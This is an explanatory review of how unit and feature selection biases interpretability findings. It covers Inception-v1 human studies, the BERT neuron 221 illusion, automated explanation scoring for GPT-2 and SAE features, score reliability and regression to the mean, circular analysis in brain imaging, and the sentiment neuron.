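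The study used randomly sampled units from two branches of Inception-v1 and 50 online participants for each type of reference image. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included photographs, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was uncovered would have scored about 63%. The photographs' ten-point lead from the first experiment therefore disappeared when the task changed, although it had held up when Borowski and colleagues changed how they selected the units. The team also repeated the original task online and found the lead again, so it was not specific to the laboratory.

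Accuracy varied much more between units than between types of reference image. A few units were easy, most were close to or just above chance, and one was clearly below it. The team also used trials with hand-picked units and photographs as attention checks, assuming that anyone paying attention would get them right. Because both were hand-picked, these trials do not isolate the effect of choosing the unit, but they suggest that a few chosen examples can make a method look much more useful than it is on a typical unit.

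### Random units from nine networks

For the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues used the original two-choice task again to test 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. They drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, because a simple random draw would have picked mostly units from the later, usually larger layers. The unweighted average over the tested units can therefore differ from the average over all units.

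Photographs worked better than synthetic images in every network where the team tested both, so the finding was not specific to Inception-v1. With photographs, most networks scored around 80%, and none of the newer or larger ones was easier to interpret than Inception-v1.

The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by having participants choose between photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the most extreme ones. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, the team tested only photographic references, and accuracy dropped further. Units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in the harder one, so a unit hand-picked for its clear top-activating images may be unclear at less extreme activations.

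### Scoring 70 million units

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. Call the two photographs *q⁺* (high activation) and *q⁻* (low activation), and the two sets of reference images *E⁺* and *E⁻*. If *s(q, E)* is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program's lean towards the strongly activating set is

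$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

and its estimated probability of answering correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}$$

The constant α sets the program's confidence, and the team fitted it to a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials. These scores correlated at 0.80 with human participants' scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows.

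The team then used the program to find the 42 untested units it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in Inception-v1 and in ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the easiest units, worst on the hardest, and in between on random ones, with significant differences between all three groups. How units are selected can therefore greatly affect the results, even in the same network where hand-picking had made little difference.

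The distribution of scores is a likely explanation. In Inception-v1, the average unit scores 0.91, the 42 easiest average 0.99 and the 42 hardest average 0.63. Most units score near the top, but some score far lower. Picking the easiest units can therefore raise the average by at most 0.09, while picking the hardest can lower it by 0.28.

A small random sample can easily miss such a tail, and selecting only clear units excludes it by design. If 5% of a network's units are close to chance, a random sample of nine has a 63% probability of containing none of them, compared with about 1% for a sample of 84.

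Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The best units were about equally clear across networks, so most of the difference between networks came from the worst units. In the networks with the most varied scores, the distribution had two peaks, one of them only slightly above chance. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of about −0.5), and deeper layers tended to have more interpretable ones. Neither pattern had been apparent in the nine-network comparison.

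Even this count excludes the first and last layers, along with units whose activation was effectively constant over the whole training set. Constant units made up more than 5% of the total in 22 of the networks. The score also has the weaknesses of the task it imitates. It uses extreme photographs, and a unit can score well by elimination, because *q⁻* resembles the weakly activating images. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

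Inception-v1 had the highest average score of all 835 networks, and researchers had long favoured it partly because it seemed easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared hand-picked and random maps in a network where random maps are unusually clear. The gap between the two would probably be much wider in a network where many units score near chance.

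## Neurons in BERT read through their strongest examples

A study that picks units at random, as Borowski and colleagues did for most of the feature maps in their experiment, can still be misled by a poor choice of inputs. A randomly chosen neuron in the language model BERT can seem to have one clear meaning in one collection of text and a different, equally clear meaning in another.

### Three meanings for neuron 221

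BERT, which Google released in 2018, converts a sentence into vectors that other programs can use to classify or compare sentences. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. They first ran the model on 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so a reader would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles".

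They then ran the same model on 58,645 Wikipedia sentences that another team had collected for a question-answering task. The strongest sentences now described events and began with dates: talks about a new football stadium in 2006, a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, a record contract for Queen in 2010. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the strongest showed a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt their label.

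### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 randomly sampled Wikipedia sentences, bringing the total to 624,712. BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the final vector at that marker to represent the whole sentence. Each of its 768 coordinates is a neuron, so there were 768 neurons to choose from.

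The team also studied random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the neurons. For a sentence with vector *x* and a direction with weights *v*, the activation is

$$a_v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} v_i\,x_i$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from one corpus. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew the corpus but not the type of set. Two of them judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences to count.

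| Ten sentences from one corpus | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a random neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Patterns among the strongest sentences also covered more of the set, nearly seven sentences on average compared with five in the random sets.

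In the general Wikipedia sample, both annotators found a pattern in all six neuron sets. A researcher who used only that corpus would have concluded that BERT's neurons are easy to interpret, and the random choice of neurons would have made the conclusion look trustworthy. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's patterns across the four corpora, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That number is approximate because annotators could report several patterns for one set, but a neuron with a single meaning should have had about one.

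### What the random directions imply

Random directions showed a pattern just as often as neurons did, so the neurons look meaningful only when compared with random sentences, where the rates were 80% and 14%. There is no reason to think that BERT has a concept for each random direction, and a researcher would probably find a pattern in almost any direction. A pattern among a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network. With so few sets, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions, but even then most random directions would have a pattern.

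Zhou and colleagues distinguished single units from random directions in image networks through ablations, but they measured effects on the network's output, and the BERT annotators never saw such effects. Later work on sparse autoencoders uses networks with random weights as a similar baseline.

The type of neuron may also matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of a layer's output. The GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI described are inside a layer, directly after a function that acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to use them individually. An informal look at two earlier layers of BERT suggested that the illusion occurs there too.

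### Why the patterns change with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes: each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there. The six annotators varied widely in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

To see how the first two causes combine, suppose a sentence's vector had only two coordinates and each corpus contained three clusters of similar sentences.

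| Corpus | Cluster | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | songs | 4 | 9 |
| Questions | jobs | 2 | 8 |
| Questions | programming | 1 | 9 |
| Wikipedia | battles | 4 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | rivers | 2 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | animals | 1 | 2 |

If the neuron is the first coordinate, the questions that activate it most are about songs and the Wikipedia sentences that activate it most are about battles, both with an activation of 4. The coordinate represents neither topic, because those clusters only happen to be furthest along it in their own corpora. Ranking by the second coordinate minus the first, a direction nobody would call a neuron, gives equally tidy results, with programming at the top of the questions (9 − 1 = 8) and animals at the top of Wikipedia (2 − 1 = 1). Some cluster has to be furthest along any direction, and its sentences will look like a concept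 because they resemble each other.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call topics like these local concepts. Sentences about songs form a cluster, but songs don't become steadily more common along any direction. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common from any starting point. If positivity were a global concept, sentences with words such as "happy" would become more common along its direction in both novels and Wikipedia. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. In the example, the word "can" would be a global concept if it became more common as the first coordinate rose in both corpora, and a dataset-level concept if it did so only among the questions.

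The team found support for each part of this account. A simple linear classifier identified a sentence's corpus with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions. To test for local concepts, the team measured whether a direction's strongest sentences were as close to each other as they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern had more overlap, as predicted, but both values are very low, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four corpora taken separately.

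BERT also seems to have some global concepts. The team took 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora, divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs had one. Across all four corpora, the token's frequency rose steadily in about 0.8% of pairs and fell steadily in another 0.8%. These shares are small, but they would total only about 0.06% if the trends in different corpora were unrelated.

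The tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly everyday words such as "can", "is" and "are", whereas the annotators had mostly reported topics and styles. The ten strongest sentences are a poor way to find a global concept because they usually have other things in common too. If a direction mixes ten global concepts, each sentence may express a different one, so the sentences may have nothing obvious in common.

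The strongest examples are also often unusual sentences. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places across all 768 neurons. One question about slang in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion, so these outliers cannot be its main cause.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This catches labels that hold in only one dataset, if the researcher compares the labels from each. A clear pattern in every dataset is not enough, since neuron 221 had one in each of the three.

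### How little the strongest examples cover

Even within one dataset, a neuron's strongest examples account for little of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ablated each unit of the image network ResNet-50 separately and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then calculated how much of a unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

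One popular labelling method uses only a unit's 15 strongest images. These make up 0.03% of the dataset and accounted for 0.26% of the average unit's effect, so they mattered about nine times as much as typical images. The strongest 10% of images accounted for 31% of the effect, and the strongest half for 77%.

Ignoring a unit's weaker activations is harmless if the same concept triggers both the weak and the strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng describe one unit for which this is mostly true and one for which it isn't, both from the last group of layers. Unit 140 responds mostly to birds throughout its range, although the kind of bird changes. Unit 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, much like the polysemantic neurons that Bricken and colleagues described.

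### Adding random text to the test

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons from text that strongly activated them. GPT-4 then had to predict each neuron's activations from its description, and not only on strongly activating text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of this test, one that uses five random excerpts and one that adds the five strongest. A neuron that rarely fires may not be active in any of five random excerpts, so the mixed version gives less noisy scores, but it also gives strong activations much more weight than they have in ordinary text.

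Testing on random excerpts exposes descriptions that are far too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only on song titles, but its description is "names". A test on song titles alone might not expose the mistake, but ordinary text contains many names that don't activate the neuron.

They rarely catch descriptions that are slightly too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts does is

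$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but it would almost always get a perfect score.

To look for such errors directly, the same paper drew 300 descriptions at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, and used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing words that fit each one. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. Among these 300, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), though excluding scores below 0.8 would weaken any correlation.

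OpenAI itself claimed less than "explained" suggests. It reported that descriptions of over 1,000 neurons, a small fraction of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that by GPT-4's scoring they covered most of each neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, as the labels in BERT did.

Mixing strong and random excerpts also lets a prediction score well just by being high on the strong excerpts, without identifying the words that activate the neuron. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on 400 of OpenAI's neurons. A rule that predicted activity throughout the five strongest excerpts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not know which excerpts were the strongest, so it cannot have used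 this rule, but the rule's higher score clearly makes 0.160 less impressive. The descriptions did contain some information. When Chen gave another model the same task, shuffling the descriptions among the neurons lowered its score from 0.197 to 0.017. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score that a rule can reach without using the description.

### Sampling every level of activation

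Most SAE features are inactive on most text, so a test with five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones may contain no weak or moderate activations. Paulo and colleagues addressed this by dividing each feature's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and drawing ten test texts from each. They added 100 texts on which the feature was inactive.

They used this test to compare three ways of choosing the 40 examples from which a language model writes the description. The figures are medians over more than 500 features, and a random description scores 0.51.

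| Examples used to write the description | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed more of the weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues note that the advantage of the broader samples would not have appeared if they had tested the descriptions only on the strongest examples. But the average gain is small, and the strongest examples scored higher, 0.70 to 0.66, on a third measure, which uses a small model to compare the description with the texts.

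The choice matters much more for some features. One feature responds to "buffer" and also to "buff", "buffet" and "Buffy". The language model described only the concept of a buffer when given the strongest examples, and that description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When given random examples, it included several of the other words, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The strongest examples worked better for a feature related to food and leftovers, producing a description that scored 0.89 on both measures. Random examples produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54, little better than guessing. Sampling from all activation levels can prevent descriptions that are too narrow, but it does not suit every feature.

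Delisle and Tan combined the two approaches, basing their descriptions on up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. The research group EleutherAI had pointed out that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad, because they seldom fit the description anyway, just as random excerpts seldom contain "2001". Delisle and Tan therefore added texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, since these are much more likely to fit a description that is slightly too broad.

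None of this removes the dependence on the corpus. A researcher could sample Quora text at every level of neuron 221's activation and never find a mention of a battle. Scores also depend on the text sample, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variation to such choices in the scoring procedure.

### Texts that a feature misses

Activating examples, strong or weak, include only texts on which the feature fired. If a feature's examples are all harmful requests, a researcher may assume that it detects harmful requests in general, although it might miss most of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 of a feature's activating examples, including the ten strongest, and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that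 activate it. The method uses no written description of the feature, so a bad description cannot cause a low score.

They applied it to an SAE from Gemma Scope with about a million features. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.24. Most of the clearly interpretable features therefore responded to similar texts, but the interpretability score was little help in identifying those that did not.

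Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. To check, the team mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with real activating examples and texts written for other features, and had people judge them without knowing which was which. The judges called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real ones. The comparison is rough with so few real examples, but unsuitable texts cannot explain most of the failures.

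Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. A researcher who looked only at activating examples would not have noticed the decline.

Measuring sensitivity would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221. If the neuron responded to every new question about the meaning of a song, it would score a perfect 1.0, even though its label leaves out the dated events and the briefcases.

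The averages also depend on which features Tian and colleagues kept. They kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and was still active on at least 90% of its examples after these were cut to about 20 tokens. Without the second rule, a feature that needs a long context would look insensitive because the texts were short. But the two rules together excluded 51% of the features in the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries and 79% in the largest. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, filtering raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Average sensitivity still declined with dictionary size when the team varied the second cutoff, but the averages describe only fairly common features that need little context, which are about a fifth of the features in the largest dictionaries.

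## Features kept because they scored well

A feature's interpretability score depends on the sample of texts, so a feature that scores 0.80 on one set might score 0.65 on another. In an average over hundreds of randomly chosen features, these differences largely cancel out. But when a researcher scores many features and keeps the best, some of those kept will have scored well only by luck.

### Why the best scores fall on a second test

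Suppose that each feature has a true score *T*, the average it would get over a very large number of tests, and that each test adds a random error *E*. Two tests of the same feature then give

$$X_1 = T + E_1 \qquad X_2 = T + E_2$$

The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between features:

$$r = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(E)}$$

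If the errors are unrelated to each other and to *T*, the two tests have only *T* in common, and their covariance is var(*T*). The slope of the line that best predicts the second score from the first is this covariance divided by the variance of the first score, which is *r*. The line passes through the mean, so

$$\text{expected retest score} = \text{mean} + r \times (\text{observed score} - \text{mean})$$

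This is regression to the mean. A feature keeps its score if the reliability is 1, but if the reliability is 0, its expected score on the second test is the average, whatever it scored on the first. The formula is exact when true scores and errors are normally distributed and often a good approximation otherwise.

If 250 features have normally distributed scores, the ten best lie on average about 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. If the reliability is 0.18, a value measured for one common interpretability score, their expected average on a second test is only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean (0.18 × 2.15), so more than four fifths of their apparent advantage was luck.

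Searching more features makes the exaggeration worse. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 features. The ten best of these would score about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean on the first test and about 0.6 on the second.

Noise also inflates the number of features that pass a high threshold. In the example, 4% of the features score more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on a given test. When reliability is 0.18, true scores vary much less than observed ones, so only about one feature in 50,000 would have a true score that high. Retesting the whole set would not expose the mistake, because about 4% would pass again, though most of them would be different features.

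*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers compare neurons' firing rates before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their initial activity, and the neurons that started low seem to respond by firing more. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the manipulation did nothing.

### Scoring the same features again

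The reliability of 0.18 comes from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), in which Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They sampled features at random, aiming for about 250 active ones per experiment. This required 300 candidates from Pythia and 2,000 from Apertus, whose features fire less often.

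A language model described each feature from up to ten texts that strongly activated it, and each description then received scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Simulation is OpenAI's original correlation score, and detection and fuzzing are versions of the tests that Paulo and colleagues introduced. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts that activate the feature most are the ones that express the concept.

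The team varied four things:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the random draw, with five draws of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest in the Pile
- the explainer, the language model that writes the description, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description, scored on the same texts as the original

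Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the variance between features divided by the sum of the variance between and within features. If features' average scores have a variance of 1 and repeated scores of the same feature have a variance of 4, the ICC is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. By the convention they follow, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

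| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description didn't change its score much, except in fuzzing. Drawing new texts made all four scores unreliable, even though they came from the same corpus and all activated the feature strongly.

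Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that this noise comes mainly from the texts used for scoring, rather than from the descriptions. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A researcher therefore cannot check whether the scores are stable by comparing descriptions.

The detection score in that example was 0.65 every time, but this is partly because the score is coarse. With ten active and ten inactive texts, each answer changes the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across Pythia features in the redraw experiment was only 0.05 to 0.06, so one answer can move a feature past many others.

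A longer test should be more reliable. If *m* tests with independent errors are averaged, the reliability of the average is

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 200 texts instead of 20. If the choice of test texts were the only source of noise, a test ten times as long would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.69. The values in the table apply to tests of about 20 texts and may be too pessimistic for longer ones.

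### Stable averages and changing top tens

Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features from different runs to see whether the same ones came out on top each time. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with *s* features in common have an index of *s*/(20 − *s*). Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, for an index of about 0.02. The lift is the observed index divided by the index expected by chance, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones.

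| Score | Lift across draws, Pythia | Lift across draws, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Detection | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Purity | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Fuzzing | 6.2 | 4.5 |

For simulation, detection and purity, two lists of ten features shared about one feature or fewer, which is close to chance. Fuzzing lists shared two or three. But when the team only paraphrased the descriptions, the detection lists for Pythia shared about nine.

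These lifts are rough estimates because there were only five draws, but the overlap is about what we would expect from scores with low reliability. If scores are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.18, two top tens from 250 features should share about 0.8 features, a lift of about 2.1. The lift observed for detection on Pythia was also about 2.1.

Across the five draws, average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia and at about 0.60 on Apertus, and average fuzzing scores were similarly stable. A researcher who looked only at these averages would not have noticed that the top ten was changing almost completely.

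Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the same stability in SAEBench's automated interpretability score, which is an average over 1,000 randomly chosen features. Five runs on one Gemma Scope dictionary averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, even though each run drew new features. The standard deviation fell to 0.002 when every run used the same 1,000 features. When errors are independent, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so an average over 1,000 features has about a thirtieth of the error of a single score. The benchmark can therefore be precise enough to compare two dictionaries even if its scores for individual features are too noisy to identify the best ones.

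Averaging does not remove errors that affect all the features at once. Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable across most conditions, but on Pythia the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, and average purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.62. Independent errors in over 200 features could not move the averages that much, so something about each draw must have raised or lowered most scores together.

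These swings also make the ICC for simulation understate how consistently simulation ranks features. The version of the ICC used for redraws counts a shift in all scores as noise, although such a shift doesn't change the ranking. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia from about zero to about 0.1, which is still poor. The lift, which depends only on the ranking, was no better than chance.

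### When the corpus changes

A feature should not become more or less interpretable because a researcher drew different texts from the same corpus. Score differences between corpora are harder to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues caution that a feature scoring well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may be specialised for certain kinds of text, in which case the difference is real.

One Pythia feature received descriptions about bacteria and disease on three of the corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and the team suggests it represents a broader idea of viruses or infection. The descriptions are obviously related, unlike those of neuron 221 in BERT.

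The team argues that specialisation is not the whole explanation, citing the Pile and C4. Both are general web text, so few features should be specialised for only one of them, but the ICC between them was still poor. The team also reports a lift of only 0.68 between their top tens for simulation. That figure may not be specific to this pair, because the detailed results list 0.68 as the average over all pairs of corpora for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus.

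The top ten for simulation changed almost completely between repeated draws from the Pile, so a similar change between corpora is not evidence of specialisation. To show specialisation, a researcher would need to find that scores differ more between corpora than between repeated draws from the same corpus.

The choice of corpus also changed which features could be sampled, as it did for Paulo and colleagues. Of the Pythia features in this experiment, 258 were active on the Pile sample, 215 on the Wikipedia sample, and 190 on all four samples. Requiring ten activating texts per feature would have cut the number of Apertus features by 51%. A ranking that compares features across corpora therefore leaves out features that are active in only some corpora, which are the most likely to be specialised.

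### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had a similar argument over brain scans. A scanner measures activity in roughly 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually select a few for closer analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select voxels and to measure the effect in them. The random errors that helped a voxel get selected are still in the data and make the effect look larger.

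Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They tested whether activity in one brain region revealed the type of object and which judgment the person was making. They first used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. Then they split the scans into two halves, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the object type and the judgment with over 90% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%.

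The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Separating the training data from the test data had not helped, because they had already used both to select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy in predicting the judgment also fell to chance, while accuracy in predicting the object type fell to about 75% but remained significant. Using the test data for both selection and testing, known as double dipping, had created the finding about the judgment and exaggerated the one about object type.

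The practice was common even in leading journals. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five of them in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. The distortion may have been small or may have affected only a side result, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong. They called circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it tends to make data look more like the hypothesis that guided the selection.

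A researcher who scores 250 features and publishes the ten best with their original scores is double dipping in the same way. This creates two problems that Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish. The scores are too high, which new data can correct. The ten features are also unrepresentative of the dictionary because they were chosen for being the best, and correcting their scores doesn't change that.

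### Selecting on one set of texts and scoring on another

To get unbiased scores, a researcher can divide the texts into two sets, choose the best features on one set and report only their scores on the other. The errors on the second set didn't affect the selection, so they are as likely to lower a selected feature's score as to raise it. The researcher must report every selected feature's new score, because dropping the features that did worse would be selecting again. Dipani and Ratan Murty separated selection from measurement this way for their category-selective units, and Zimmermann and colleagues did the same for their easiest and hardest units.

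A researcher who repeats a test to check whether particular descriptions are accurate should keep those descriptions and change only the test texts. If the claim is that the features are easy to describe, the researcher should also have a language model write new descriptions from new examples, because the original descriptions may have benefited from an unusually lucky set of examples.

Splitting a fixed set of texts leaves less data for both selecting features and scoring them. Halving a test with a reliability of 0.18 lowers its reliability to about 0.10. The true scores of the ten best features from 250 would then average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean true score instead of 0.9. The reported scores would be unbiased but less precise. A researcher can also swap the two sets, repeat the procedure and average the results. That uses all the data, but the two rounds will usually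 select different features, so the average measures how well the selection method works rather than how well any one list of features scores.

In brain imaging, one of the main disagreements was over the time and money needed for double experiments. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues), five researchers who had taken part in the debate answered the same questions separately. The statistician Thomas Nichols wrote that "life is too short and research budgets too limited" to require double experiments. He accepted exaggerated effect sizes in a paper if the researchers labelled them clearly and had used a valid test to detect the effect. Edward Vul thought these effect sizes could only mislead. All five agreed that statistical inferences based on them are never acceptable.

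Retesting is much easier for interpretability researchers, who can usually run the model on more text instead of dividing what they have. Van der Ben and colleagues made 5,970 calls to a language model for the Pythia redraws, or about five for each feature in each draw. At that rate, retesting ten selected features once would take about 50 calls. Choosing better features in the first place takes more calls because the researcher has to retest every feature. By the formula for averaged tests, raising the reliability of detection from 0.18 to 0.75 would take 14 draws, or about 17,000 calls and 17 hours at the experiment's pace.

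Rare features are harder to retest, because a researcher may have to search a lot of text to find enough new examples that activate them. If the researcher drops them instead, the final list contains only features common enough to test twice.

The five researchers also agreed that new scans of the same people count as independent data for a claim about those people, but that a claim about people in general requires new people. By the same reasoning, testing ten selected features on new texts from the Pile can show how well they would score on other texts from the Pile, but not how they would score on Wikipedia or whether the ten best features of another dictionary would do as well.

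## Neurons and circuits chosen because they matter for a task

Researchers who want to explain a particular ability rarely choose units at random, because most of a network has little to do with any one task. They pick a task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, and search for units that predict the right answer or that the model needs to produce it. The units they find are related to the task, but the search doesn't show whether other units would work equally well or whether the chosen ones do the same job on other inputs.

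### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent model processes text in order and updates a fixed set of numbers as it goes. This one had 4,096 such numbers, or neurons. They trained it only to predict the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

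To see what the model had learned, the team ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the 4,096 values at the end of each review, and trained a linear classifier to predict from them whether the review was positive. They used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the classifier's loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{reviews}} \log P(\text{correct label}) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{4096} |w_i|$$

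Here *w_i* is the weight on neuron *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the classifier relies on a few neurons. When Radford and colleagues inspected how much each neuron contributed, they found one that tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its values formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

A simple cut-off on this neuron classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, while all 4,096 neurons together reached 92.88%. The team inferred from this small gap that the neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. When they fixed the neuron at a positive or negative value, the model wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, although some of the negative ones contained favourable sentences.

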